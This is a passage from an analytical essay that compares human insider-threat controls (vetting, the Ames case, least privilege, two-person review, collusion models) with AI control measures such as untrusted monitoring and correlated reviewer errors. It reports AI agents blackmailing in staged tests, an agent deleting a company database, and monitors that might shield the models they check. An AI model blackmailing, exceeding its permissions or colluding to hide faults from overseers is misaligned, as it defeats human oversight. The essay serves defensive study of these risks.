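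The 20% rate may be wrong for real work. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. But the people who design a scenario may also force the model to choose between blackmail and failing at its goal, when in a real office it could usually write to somebody else. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the specific circumstances of each use, which should make the rate more realistic but would not show how often those circumstances occur.

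Staged scenarios are better for comparing two arrangements than for predicting how many incidents will occur. If a model resorts to blackmail less often when it has an escalation channel, that is some evidence that the channel would also help in real use, even if both rates are far higher than they would be there. The comparison could mislead if the channel led the model to treat the scenario as a test. A result from June 2025 applies to the models of that time, so a company would have to repeat the experiment on the model it uses.

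### Malice and carelessness

All of these explanations are about people who acted deliberately. But careless and accidental incidents outnumbered deliberate ones in the Trellix survey, and the American definitions cover both kinds. Pistillo and colleagues point out that harm counts even if the insider believed the action was righteous or harmless. US government training material distinguishes a "leak", a deliberate disclosure to the media, from a "spill", which is accidental.

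A broad definition makes sense when an organisation is deciding what to protect, because a deleted database is lost whatever the reason. It is less helpful after an incident, when the organisation has to decide what to change. An employee who sent a file to the wrong address may need a simpler procedure, while one who sold the file needs investigating.

With a model, the malice may also be someone else's. Martin and Mercer classify AI behaviour as intentional or unintentional by what the people around the system did. A contractor might plant a hidden way to alter the system's goals later, or a disgruntled employee might use the system to write fake customer complaints. In other cases, the developers failed to foresee how someone could misuse their product. A company that asks only whether the model is disloyal could overlook the contractor.

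Treating an overeager agent as a spy causes several problems. If PocketOS had decided that the agent that deleted its database was a saboteur, it might have switched to another company's agent and left in place the permission to delete things without asking. The new agent could then have run into the same login problem and done the same thing. PocketOS would also have had reason to distrust the old agent's account of what it had been trying to do, which may be the quickest way to find the cause of an honest mistake.

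Tighter restrictions can also cause trouble. The chief information officer who hacked his old company acted out of humiliation, and there is no good reason to expect that motive in a model. But overeager agents tend to go wrong when something blocks their work, and a company that suspects sabotage may add many new restrictions. Those that prevent serious harm are worth having. They should give the agent a safe way to stop and ask, or it may look for a way around them.

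Searching for one kind of insider can also make another kind harder to spot. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer, spied for the Soviet Union out of communist conviction, whereas Ames did it for money. Taylor and Snow report a reviewer's suggestion that the CIA may have struggled to spot people like Ames while searching for people like Philby. A company looking for AI agents with secret hostile goals might likewise pay little attention to one that goes too far in trying to finish its work, although most of the events DeepMind's monitor flagged involved no adversarial intent.

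The opposite mistake is to attribute every incident to overeagerness, which would excuse a hostile model. A developer can test for overeagerness by rerunning the task without the obstacle. If the agent then does no harm, overeagerness becomes more likely. The developer should be much more worried if the agent does the same damage even when it doesn't help with the task. Concealment is also concerning but inconclusive, and Martin and Mercer don't treat it as proof that the trading model meant to deceive anyone.

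## Vetting before access, and limits on access afterwards

An employer that cannot tell who will turn against it can still decide who gets access and how much. The US government does both on a large scale. About four million people hold its security clearances, which allow them to see classified information.

### How the US government clears people

Steve Kelly (2025), in *[Fireside Chat] Control & Computer Security*, a former FBI special agent, described the vetting process to AI control researchers. An applicant first fills in a long questionnaire about their past. Investigators then check the answers, sometimes going back to when the applicant was 18, and may knock on neighbours' doors. Investigations for high-risk posts, including those that need a top secret clearance, took 82 days on average in the spring of 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026)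 from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the government.

Most federal workers start work before their vetting is complete, under a preliminary determination based on quick checks such as fingerprints. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts the share at about 80%, though only about half of agencies had recently supplied data.

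After the investigation, an official judges the file against a common set of published guidelines. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) says in *Personnel Vetting* (2025) that it makes 85% of federal clearance decisions. At 39 agencies, software now decides the simpler vetting cases.

A clearance sets the highest level of classified information a person may see. The levels are confidential, secret and top secret, with more restricted compartments above. The person must also need the information for their work. An analyst with a top secret clearance who studies Russian submarines has no right to read the file of an agent in Havana.

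Officials used to reinvestigate clearance holders every few years. Under Trusted Workforce 2.0, which began in 2018, they have moved to continuous vetting, in which computers check records for new information and alert a security officer. For example, the FBI can report a change in someone's criminal record in real time, and DCSA has been extending this service to more contractors (DCSA, 2026). By the end of 2024, agencies had enrolled everyone who held a national security post (Government Executive, 2025). In June 2026, DCSA stopped offering the old reinvestigations, with a few exceptions.

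The new system depends on people to follow up on its alerts. In one quarter of 2026, the number of alerts waiting for an investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025) noted that delays to a new computer system have also slowed the reform. The council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor".

### How Aldrich Ames kept his clearance

Aldrich Ames passed his first vetting at the CIA in 1962. He told the polygraph examiner that he and a friend had once taken a delivery bicycle from a liquor store while drunk, and investigators found nothing against him in police or credit records. He began selling secrets to the KGB 23 years later. Probably nothing that investigators could have found in 1962 would have warned of this.

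The later checks had a better chance of catching Ames. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes a routine polygraph in May 1986, a year after Ames began spying. His reactions suggested deception when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had tried to recruit him. Ames explained that he was about to move to Rome and worried that the Soviets might approach him there. The examiner accepted this, repeated the questions and passed him. FBI specialists who read the charts in 1993 concluded that nobody had resolved the deception.

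In November 1989, a colleague reported that Ames was living beyond his means. The colleague knew the family and knew that his wife's relatives were not rich. An investigator found three large cash transactions and no mortgage on Ames's new house, but left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over the case.

The CIA eventually opened a new background investigation of Ames, which it finished on 12 April 1991. Several co-workers mentioned his spending, and one said he wouldn't be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, then took it back. Ames took his next polygraph the same day, and the examiners did not have the investigation's findings. He again showed signs of deception, this time about contacts with foreigners. Four days later a different examiner passed him. The CIA's investigators became less suspicious as a result, and that autumn they put their inquiry into Ames on hold.

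The CIA handled Ames's polygraph badly, whatever the test's accuracy in general. The examiners lacked the investigators' evidence, so they treated the test as routine, and the investigators then treated the result as reassurance. The CIA Inspector General concluded that it took nearly three years from 1991 to identify and arrest Ames because the agency's effort was inadequate, not because he was careful.

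Vetting may still deter people whom it would fail to catch. Ames later claimed that he might not have started spying if he had known he would face a polygraph the following year. A convicted spy's account of himself is weak evidence, and he also said that passing the test had given him confidence.

The CIA did little to restrict what Ames could see, either. After the 1989 tip, he moved to a post with access to data on double agents. In 1993, when he was already the main suspect, a change in the computer system gave him access to more classified files, and he copied some onto floppy disks. The FBI searched his office that June and found 144 classified documents, most unrelated to his job.

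In August 1992, investigators finally exposed him by matching his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet official. Continuous vetting might have helped if it had covered financial records. The Treasury had a report of a $13,000 cash deposit from 1985, but the CIA did not learn about it until 1990. Somebody would still have had to investigate, though, and the CIA had neglected a much more specific warning from a colleague.

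### Keeping vetting separate from monitoring

Kelly explains that in US agencies a security division does the vetting and a different, smaller team runs the insider-threat programme. That team assumes that vetting has already let someone dangerous through, or that a loyal employee has since changed. It can use all the agency's records to look for odd behaviour. Kelly recommends giving the team some independence from the security division, much as a company keeps its audit committee separate, so that nobody is judging their own work. Many agencies already had such programmes, but the government set common standards for them only after Chelsea Manning's disclosures.

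Shlegeris asked Kelly how the government divides its effort between vetting and monitoring, because AI developers have to make a similar choice between alignment and control. Kelly guessed that the security programme as a whole was many times larger than the insider-threat team. When Shlegeris pressed him on vetting and monitoring specifically, he said he didn't know, so AI developers have no government ratio to copy.

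The Ames case shows a danger in separating vetting from later monitoring. According to the Inspector General, the CIA's counterintelligence centre did not share information fully with the office that ran background checks and polygraphs. An AI company could repeat the mistake if one team tests a model before release and another monitors it afterwards. Suppose the testers saw the model delete files without permission in 3 of 1,000 runs. If the monitoring team never learned this, it might dismiss the first deletion after release as a glitch.

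### Least privilege and emergency access

Under the principle of least privilege, each person gets only the access their job requires. In Kelly's example, someone working on one project should not be able to open the company's personnel or financial data or walk into its server farm. This limits the damage a malicious or careless person can do, even when vetting has failed.

Software companies often apply the principle through administrative interfaces. Suppose a customer's order is stuck in a database. An engineer could log in to the live machine and fix it, but the same login would let them read or delete every other order. An administrative interface could instead offer a command that releases a stuck order and does nothing else.

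Eventually, something will go wrong that none of the prepared commands can fix, and the engineer will need emergency access, known as breakglass. Redwood Research, drawing on Google's book about secure systems, points out that companies can practically require a second engineer's approval or a later review because these cases are rare. Regular reviews also discourage people from using emergency access just to save time.

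If the PocketOS agent had worked through an interface with no command for deleting a database, it would have had to request emergency access before it could delete one.

Emergency access is harder to keep rare with AI agents. If ten engineers each use it once a month, someone has ten cases to review, but 5,000 copies of an agent using it at the same rate would produce 5,000. The company could add commands to the interface until the agents seldom needed emergency access, but every copy could misuse each new command.

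### Snowden and the cost of inconvenience

People who work under tight limits often want to loosen them, and Kelly says that many security mistakes come from people taking shortcuts to get their work done. He worked in a secure office where he couldn't carry his phone, and he went in every day during the pandemic because he couldn't do the work at home. Taxpayers pay for such arrangements in government, but a start-up may feel it has no money for security.

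Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large number of classified documents in 2013. Agencies were still tightening their controls after Manning's disclosures. Kelly considers Snowden's disclosures much more damaging than Manning's because they included more closely guarded material.

Shlegeris told Kelly that Snowden had asked colleagues for their passwords to systems he could not enter, saying he needed them for his job. If so, the NSA had limited Snowden's access, and his colleagues, trying to help, let him get around those limits. Nobody disputes that Snowden had authorised access to classified information, but he has denied tricking colleagues out of their passwords. Kelly declined to discuss the facts, and Shlegeris seems to have been speaking from memory, since he also misdated the leak to 2008.

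Kelly says that sharing a password would no longer be enough to give someone access, because classified systems now require a second proof of identity. But a helpful colleague could still look up a document and pass it on. When staff often take such shortcuts, a real insider threat is also harder to spot, as Shlegeris suggested. If half the staff in an office borrow each other's logins, an investigator can infer very little from a borrowed login.

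People who supervise agents face the same temptation. An employee who has to approve an agent's commands 50 times a day may eventually give it blanket permission. The agent can gain this access without deceiving anyone or requesting a single harmful command.

### Trust based on character and trust based on incapacity

Officials grant a person security clearance on evidence of good character, whereas control researchers trust a model because its capabilities are limited, whatever its goals might be.

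Evidence that a model lacks an ability can stay valid for longer than evidence of good character, because a model's abilities stay much the same as long as nobody alters the model or gives it new tools. By contrast, Ames's character, or at least his circumstances, changed long after his first vetting, and the CIA let him keep his access to secrets for years after colleagues had noticed his new wealth.

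However, a model loses this kind of trust as it becomes more capable. A bank can ask its best accountant to check the work of its second best, but an AI developer that uses its most capable model as a checker no longer has the original reason for trusting it.

The trusted models therefore fall further behind as the best models improve. Suppose researchers could measure ability on a single scale, and any model scoring above 50 could carry out a harmful plan against a company. If the best model scores 60, the company can use a trusted checker that is only 10 points behind it. When the best model reaches 90, the checker still can't score above 50, so the gap is at least 40 points.

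Better defences can raise the limit. If the company stops its models from changing live data, a model might need a score of 65 to do serious harm, and the company could then trust a stronger checker. But the gap would still grow unless the limit rose as fast as the best model's score.

A large capability gap between the checker and the model it checks matters more for some checks than for others. A weak model can probably tell that a command would delete a database, even if a much stronger model wrote it, but it may not notice a flaw that the stronger model has spread across thousands of lines of code. For work like this, the company could restrict the stronger model to what the checker can follow, pay people to review what it can't, or accept a checker that the company cannot fully trust.

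### Vetting each version of a model

A developer can test a model thousands of times, although the model has no neighbours to interview or credit record to check. Shlegeris compares a model to an employee who lives for a million years. An employer could justify spending a thousand years of effort on testing such an employee, because the results would apply to so much work.

Even a large number of clean tests leaves room for rare failures. If a model does harm in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, a developer could say with 95% confidence that the model does harm in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such cases. A company that gave the model a million similar tasks a year might still see nearly 1,000 harmful acts. The calculation assumes that the model behaves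 the same way in deployment as in tests, which may be false if it can recognise a test.

Test results apply only to the version tested. The CIA planned to polygraph Ames every five years, but a company may replace its model after a few weeks. It may also give the new version all the old one's permissions, though no agency would give a new employee their predecessor's clearance. A company could instead start each new version on limited work while testing continues, much as federal workers start on a preliminary determination. For example, RobotCorp plans to let an untested version propose code but not add it to the product.

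Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to keep checking that its models are reliable after it buys them. They also want a written list of behaviours that would disqualify a model from access, the nearest equivalent to the guidelines for people. Continuous vetting is meant to catch changes in a person's life, such as an arrest. For a model, the important changes are new tools, instructions or permissions, so it would make more sense to retest after each of these than on fixed dates.

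### Whether AI workers need an employee's access

Least privilege is most useful if a company can divide an AI worker's job into narrow roles, which Shlegeris doubts. Wherever an agent lacks access an engineer would have, a person has to step in. An agent might fix a fault in ten minutes and then wait a day for somebody to release the fix. A single agent for the whole job is also likely to be cheaper and easier to build than several with separate permissions. Companies in a hurry will find that attractive, even if they would prefer tighter limits.

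Engineers who favour narrow roles reply that companies already resist this temptation with their human developers. Narrow roles may also suit agents better than people. Someone who had to repeat one step a thousand times, asking for permission each time, would probably quit. An agent could request access to a few rows of a table, finish the task and give up the access with little delay. An agent can also read the documentation for an unfamiliar system much faster than a new employee.

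Companies that use many copies of one model have another reason to divide the work. A company can dismiss one of 100 developers for repeatedly releasing broken code and lose 1% of its team, but if one of 100 copies of a model does the same, any change to the model affects all 100. Giving the copies separate roles would at least limit what a faulty copy could reach. Separate roles offer less protection against deliberate sabotage if the copies would help each other.

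If agents can do valuable work in short, separate tasks, a company can start a fresh agent for each task and give it only the permissions for that task. But a long project may need an agent that remembers months of decisions. That agent would accumulate knowledge of the company's systems even if its permissions changed every day, and it would be harder to replace.

On either view, an agent doesn't need to edit the records of its own actions or control the system that grants permissions. It also doesn't need to reach the machines that run the model, so any attempt to reach them would deserve an investigation.

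For the rest, a company could start with narrow permissions and record every task an agent couldn't finish without more access. If agents completed 95 of 100 tasks within their limits, emergency access might be enough for the other five. If they completed only 40, Shlegeris would look right about that kind of work. Starting with broad permissions would also show which ones the agents used, but a mistake during the trial could destroy a database. With narrow permissions, a mistake would usually cause only a delay.

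## Requiring a second person, and how people collude

Some permissions are dangerous even when they are narrow. A bank clerk who can only send transfers can still empty an account. Organisations often require a second person for actions like this.

Under separation of duties, an organisation splits a job between people so that nobody can complete it alone. In a bank, one employee might enter a large transfer and another release it. Under the two-person rule, two people must be present for the same action or both approve it. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, notes that the rule is routine in handling nuclear weapons, and that the forces guarding Russia's weapons use a three-person version. Code review resembles both controls, since one engineer writes a change and another approves it.

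All these arrangements assume the second person is competent, attentive and independent. A soldier who doesn't understand a weapon could watch a colleague tamper with it and notice nothing. A bank employee with 200 transfers to release before lunch may not read any of them. And a reviewer who is in on the author's plan will approve a harmful change however carefully they read it.

### How rare a corrupt pair should be

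Suppose one employee in 1,000 is corrupt, and the company picks a reviewer at random for each change to its code. The chance that the author and the reviewer are both corrupt is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

If the staff submit a million changes a year, about 1,000 will come from corrupt authors, and only about one of those will go to a corrupt reviewer.

Corrupt pairs can handle far more changes if authors choose their own reviewers. Let *c* be the chance that a corrupt author gets a corrupt reviewer. Random assignment keeps *c* at 1 in 1,000. If every corrupt author has an accomplice and always picks them, *c* is 1, and corrupt pairs handle one change in 1,000 instead of one in a million. If only a tenth of corrupt authors have an accomplice, corrupt pairs handle one change in 10,000, still 100 times as many as under random assignment.

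Corrupt employees may not know about each other, and asking a colleague to collude is risky, so *c* will probably be well below 1. But an author without an accomplice can still pick a reviewer who approves everything within a minute.

Random assignment has a loophole too. An author who can withdraw and resubmit a change gets a new reviewer each time, and after 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of having drawn a corrupt one. The company can prevent this by sending a resubmitted change back to its original reviewer.

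The one-in-a-million figure also leaves out honest mistakes. Suppose all 1,000 changes from corrupt authors are harmful, and honest reviewers miss one in ten. Honest reviewers will then let through about 100 harmful changes, and corrupt reviewers about one. A company that already assigns reviewers at random should therefore worry more about review quality than about collusion.

That advice depends on corruption being rare and on one employee's corruption being unrelated to another's. Redwood Research thinks random assignment works very well in a company with few spies but is useless against AI models, whose copies may all be hostile.

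### How often people collude

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly collects cases of people defrauding their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Almost half involved more than one person.

| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
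| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

These figures are consistent with the one-in-a-million calculation, because they cover only frauds that succeeded for a while before someone discovered them. Separation of duties can raise the share of frauds that involve collusion. Suppose 100 employees try to steal alone and five try with an accomplice. A rule that stops 95 of the lone thieves and none of the others prevents about 90% of the thefts, but half of the ten that remain involve collusion.

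The share also ranged from 33% to 72% across regions, so the overall figure depends partly on where the investigators work. The United States and Canada, where collusion was relatively uncommon, accounted for 43% of the cases.

ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can get around controls that would stop one person. This is plausible, but a large fraud may also need more people to carry it out, so the table doesn't show how much an accomplice adds to the loss.

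Many accomplices did not work for the victim. Other employees made up 48% of them, vendors 29% and customers 11%. The median loss was $200,000 in cases involving other employees, $240,000 with vendors and $372,000 with customers. Choosing a reviewer at random offers little protection against outside accomplices. If a supplier inflates an invoice and secretly passes part of the money to the buyer who ordered the goods, an honest colleague in accounts will see a real supplier, a real delivery and a matching order. To catch the fraud, the colleague would need to know what the goods should have cost.

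Some fraudsters also avoided involving a second person. Investigators described 12% of fraudsters as controlling or unwilling to share duties. Frauds by people with this trait were among the longest-running, with a median of at least 18 months, compared with 12 months for all cases. Reluctance to share duties doesn't prove fraud, since many honest employees dislike it too, but it is a good reason for a manager to insist that the duties be shared.

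### Tirole's model of a bribed supervisor

Even strangers may collude if one can pay the other. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper published in revised form in 1986, the economist Jean Tirole studies how such collusion affects an organisation that relies on supervisors. He considers an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. The owner can't base wages on the pieces' true quality, so the supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many were faulty.

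If the supervisor and the worker cannot pay each other secretly, the owner's problem is easy to solve. The owner pays the supervisor a fixed wage, so the supervisor has no reason to lie. The owner also pays the worker less after a bad report, so the worker has a reason to take care.

Now suppose that secret payments are possible and that a bad report would cost the worker $100. The supervisor earns the same wage whether the report is good or bad. The worker can pay the supervisor $50 for a good report, which leaves each of them $50 better off. The owner then gets good reports whatever the quality of the work, so employing the supervisor has no benefit.

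The owner could respond by paying the supervisor $120 for each bad report. The worker would then have to offer more than $120 to avoid losing $100, so a bribe no longer makes sense. In general, the supervisor's bonus has to be at least as large as the worker's penalty, which makes heavy penalties expensive to enforce. The 1986 version of the model uses such rewards and assumes that the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. If the supervisor could invent faults, the bonus would encourage them to file false reports, or to demand money from the worker for not filing them.

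A bonus can also fail if the worker and supervisor make their deal before the work begins. The worker could make faulty pieces on purpose and lose $100 so that the supervisor collects $120. They could then split the $20 gain, and the owner would be paying for bad work. In Tirole's example, where the owner sees only that the pieces have arrived, no pay scheme can solve the problem.

Tirole's remedy is to tie the supervisor's pay to a result the owner can observe, such as how many pieces customers return. The supervisor then loses money when the work is poor, and so has a reason to be strict. However, customers may return pieces for reasons the supervisor could not have detected, and a supervisor who dislikes risk will want higher pay to make up for that.

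*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006), a later extension of the model, covers the case where a worker pays the supervisor not to inspect at all, so the supervisor has no findings to hide. The owner can ignore this possibility if inspection is cheap and likely to find something.

Tirole expects most bribes to take forms other than money, and cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers. People who work together for years have more chances to return favours. Tirole thinks this helps explain why firms bring in outside consultants and why governments have corps of civil servants who move from post to post. Newcomers are more independent, but they usually know less about the work.

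Paying code reviewers for each change they approve rewards them for doing what a dishonest author wants. Fixed pay is better, but it leaves a reviewer with little to lose by doing a friend a favour. A bonus for finding faults is worth trying if a third person confirms each fault and authors cannot profit by planting faults. It also matters who chooses and pays the reviewer, as researchers found in an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

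Pay can turn colluding employees against each other only if their interests already differ. Two employees who want to sabotage a product for the same cause don't need to bribe each other, and a bonus may not tempt either to report the other.

### When more guards make a site less secure

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards at American nuclear sites could make them less secure. Many experts had wanted more guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for much the same reason that a manager might add more checkers in case one is corrupt or careless.

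A single fault can defeat every safeguard at once. Sagan illustrates this with aircraft engines, in a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. A spare engine can keep an aircraft flying, but it can also explode and destroy the others. Sagan supposes that 40% of engine failures are explosions that do this. If each engine failed once in 1,000 flights, an aircraft with one engine would crash about 10 times in 10,000 flights. With two engines it would crash about 8 times, and with three about 12 times. Two engines are already very unlikely to both stop on the same flight, so the main effect of a third is to add another engine that could explode.

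Guards can be dangerous in the same way, because any of them might be working for the attackers. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her. If one guard in 1,000 is corrupt, the chance that a site has at least one corrupt guard is about 0.5% with five guards and 2% with 20.

The two-person rule also adds people, but it reduces this risk because neither of them can act alone. A thief must win over both keyholders if a vault needs two different keys, but can choose either one if they hold copies of the same key. In code review, requiring a second approval makes sabotage harder, but letting 50 more engineers approve changes by themselves makes it easier, at least where authors choose their reviewers.

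Sagan's next concern is shirking. A spare engine does not run less reliably because there is another one on the wing, but guards may pay less attention if they expect their colleagues to notice an intruder. Sagan illustrates this with a guard who is 75% effective alone, and supposes that each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn, who replied to Sagan in the same journal, thought it more plausible that each additional guard would reduce everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level. If *n* guards are each effective with probability *e*, the chance that at least one of them is effective is 1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which gives these results:

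| Guards | Sagan's assumption | Bunn's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

A site should stop at two guards under Sagan's assumption, but under Bunn's it gains a little from a third and a fourth and loses very little by adding more. Bunn points out that nobody has published data on how strong the effect is. He also doubts that guards become useless once there are six, since experienced managers around the world employ far more than that.

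The last of Sagan's three dangers is overconfidence, because people who believe they have a backup may take greater risks. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber O-rings in each critical joint of its booster rockets, so that the second would seal the joint if the first leaked. The night before the January 1986 launch, engineers worried about the cold. Four managers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, supported a delay until a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold stiffened both rings, and the shuttle was destroyed. A company could make a similar mistake if it added a reviewer for an AI agent, felt safer, and then let the agent make changes to live systems that it would not have allowed before.

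Historians disagree about what caused the Challenger disaster. Some blame NASA's trust in the second O-ring. Others blame pressure to launch on time, or NASA's habit of accepting risks that nobody had proved to be extreme. Either could have contributed alongside the trust in the second ring.

Bunn accepts that this is a reason to think before hiring, but not to keep guard forces small. A larger force may have enough people to apply the two-person rule where a small one does not. It can also survive a traitor more easily. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, whereas the same loss would barely weaken a force of 20. Numbers can improve morale too. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned. But Bunn adds that a site hiring in a hurry may do weaker background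 checks and let in a malicious insider.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates Sagan's three ideas on a computer. Corrupt guards could make security fall as the force grew, especially if the site's ability to supervise its guards did not grow too. Shirking wasted effort and made the corrupt-guard problem worse. Overconfidence did not reduce security by itself, but it left the site more vulnerable to a corrupt guard. The simulation shows that Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but it can't show how common these problems are because it starts from his hypotheses. Sagan said at a Stanford event, recorded in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), that his exchange with Bunn had made them both realise how little good empirical work there was on insiders.

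Sagan's warning therefore applies most clearly when each new person could do serious harm alone, when nobody can tell who has stopped paying attention, or when managers use the extra protection as a reason to take more risk. A software company can measure shirking directly. If one reviewer working alone catches 90% of harmful changes, two reviewers who make independent mistakes will together catch more than that only if each still catches more than about 68%. Bunn proposed measuring guards' performance in mock attacks, but guards know when an exercise is under way and are unlikely to shirk during it. A company could avoid this problem by mixing planted changes like RobotCorp's into the ordinary queue, so that reviewers don't know which ones are tests.

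## When the reviewer is a copy of the reviewed

A developer has few reviewers to choose from for its best model's work. People are slow, and trusted models may be too weak to follow what a much stronger model has written. The developer could instead use another untrusted model, often a copy of the one that did the work. Control researchers call this untrusted monitoring.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Shlegeris imagined an AI company running perhaps 100,000 AI workers at once, each about 15 times as fast as a person. Together they would do the work of about 1.5 million people. If one human reviewer could keep up with the output of 50 people, the company would need 30,000 reviewers.

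One of the main layers of Google DeepMind's security plan uses AI "supervisors" to check whether an agent's reasoning is going off track, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026). A supervisor that can follow a very capable agent's reasoning may be too capable to count as trusted.

A copy of the model under review can follow anything that model can, and it works just as fast. But if the model is hostile, the copy may be too.

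### How correlation weakens a second reviewer

The earlier figure of one corrupt pair in a million is right only if one employee's corruption is unrelated to another's, and copies of a model have much more in common than employees do. Let *p* be the chance that an agent is bad, meaning that it would cause a certain kind of harm as an author and let it through as a reviewer. Let ρ be the correlation between author and reviewer, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always both good or both bad. Then

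P(both bad) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the chance that two unrelated agents are both bad. The second term is the covariance, the extra chance that comes from what the two have in common. If *p* is 10%, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation ρ | Chance that both are bad | Chance that the reviewer is bad if the author is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
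| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 1, neither the second reviewer nor a hundred more like it would add any protection against this failure, though they might still catch other problems, such as a misread instruction.

When bad agents are rare, even a slight correlation between reviewer and reviewed greatly raises the chance that both are bad. If one employee in 1,000 is corrupt, a correlation of 0.01 raises the share of pairs in which both are corrupt from one in a million to about 11 in a million.

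A copy can still be worth using when the correlation is fairly high. Suppose a trusted model catches 40% of harmful changes, while a copy of the author catches 90% if it is good and none if it is bad. With *p* at 10% and ρ at 0.5, the copy is good in 45% of the cases where the author is bad, so it catches about 40% of the harmful changes, the same as the trusted model. Using both would catch about 64%, if a good copy's misses are unrelated to the trusted model's. At a correlation of 1, the copy catches nothing and the trusted model still catches 40%. A company that cannot estimate ρ should therefore keep the trusted model even if it adds a copy.

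Two copies can fail together because they make the same errors, because they have the same goals, or because they coordinate their actions. Each cause needs different evidence, though people often treat all three as one problem. To look for shared errors, a developer can give both copies problems with known answers and count how often they fail together. To look for shared goals, it has to put the reviewer in a situation where an honest report would lead to something the reviewer might want to prevent. To look for coordination, it has to examine cases where agents had a chance to help each other.

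### Shared errors

Software engineers faced the problem of shared errors long before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several programmers write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output when the programs disagree. With three versions, one faulty program does no harm as long as the other two work correctly on that input.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They ran a million tests on each of 27 versions of a program, all written from the same specification. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle's blog, many versions failed in exactly the same way on the same input. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

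Supporters of N-version programming replied that better development practices could make failures independent, and cited their own experiments with different results. The original experiment covered only one programming problem. It also did not show that extra versions are useless, since a second version can still catch some of the first one's faults even if their failures are partly correlated.

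Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish that failures are independent in software that must be extremely reliable. The same difficulty arises with AI reviewers. If two reviewers each miss one harmful change in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same change one time in a million. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, a company would have to plant about three million harmful changes and find that none got past both reviewers.

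N-version programming used to be expensive because people had to write every version. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made it much cheaper and that people are experimenting with it again. But a company might now get all its versions from one model, whereas the 1986 versions at least came from different programmers.

Different models often make the same mistakes, so using one to review another helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, with more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%.

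Models from the same company or with the same basic design tended to make more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. This makes it harder for a developer to find reviewers that are accurate and make different errors from the model they review.

The 60% figure is how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both failed. It doesn't measure how often both failed, so it is not a value for ρ. Even two strangers might choose the same wrong answer if a question has one that is very tempting.

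Still, a reviewer that makes the same error as the author will not catch it. Kim and colleagues tested this by using some models to mark other models' answers. The markers overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because they accepted a wrong answer whenever they would have given the same one. The effect was especially strong for models from the marker's own company.

Agreement among many models is not a reliable safeguard either. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong answers, about 23% of the models would have given the most common one. The actual share varied widely, and on some questions all 37 models gave the same wrong answer.

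*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a more recent study, found an even stronger pattern. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the others often outvoted it.

A company with several AI reviewers might therefore do better to ask a person whenever the reviewers disagree. In the Colombian test, this rule would have let through errors on at most 1.6% of the questions, compared with 15.7% for the majority vote. But people would have had to settle at least 14% of the questions, which may be too many for a company that turned to AI reviewers because people were too slow.

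All these errors were accidental. A hostile author would not choose its flaws at random, so a reviewer that does well on ordinary mistakes may do worse on deliberate ones.

### Shared goals

A reviewer may also notice a fault and choose not to report it. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worries that AI monitors will protect the models they are supposed to check. She told Axios that "the entire oversight architecture breaks" if they do.

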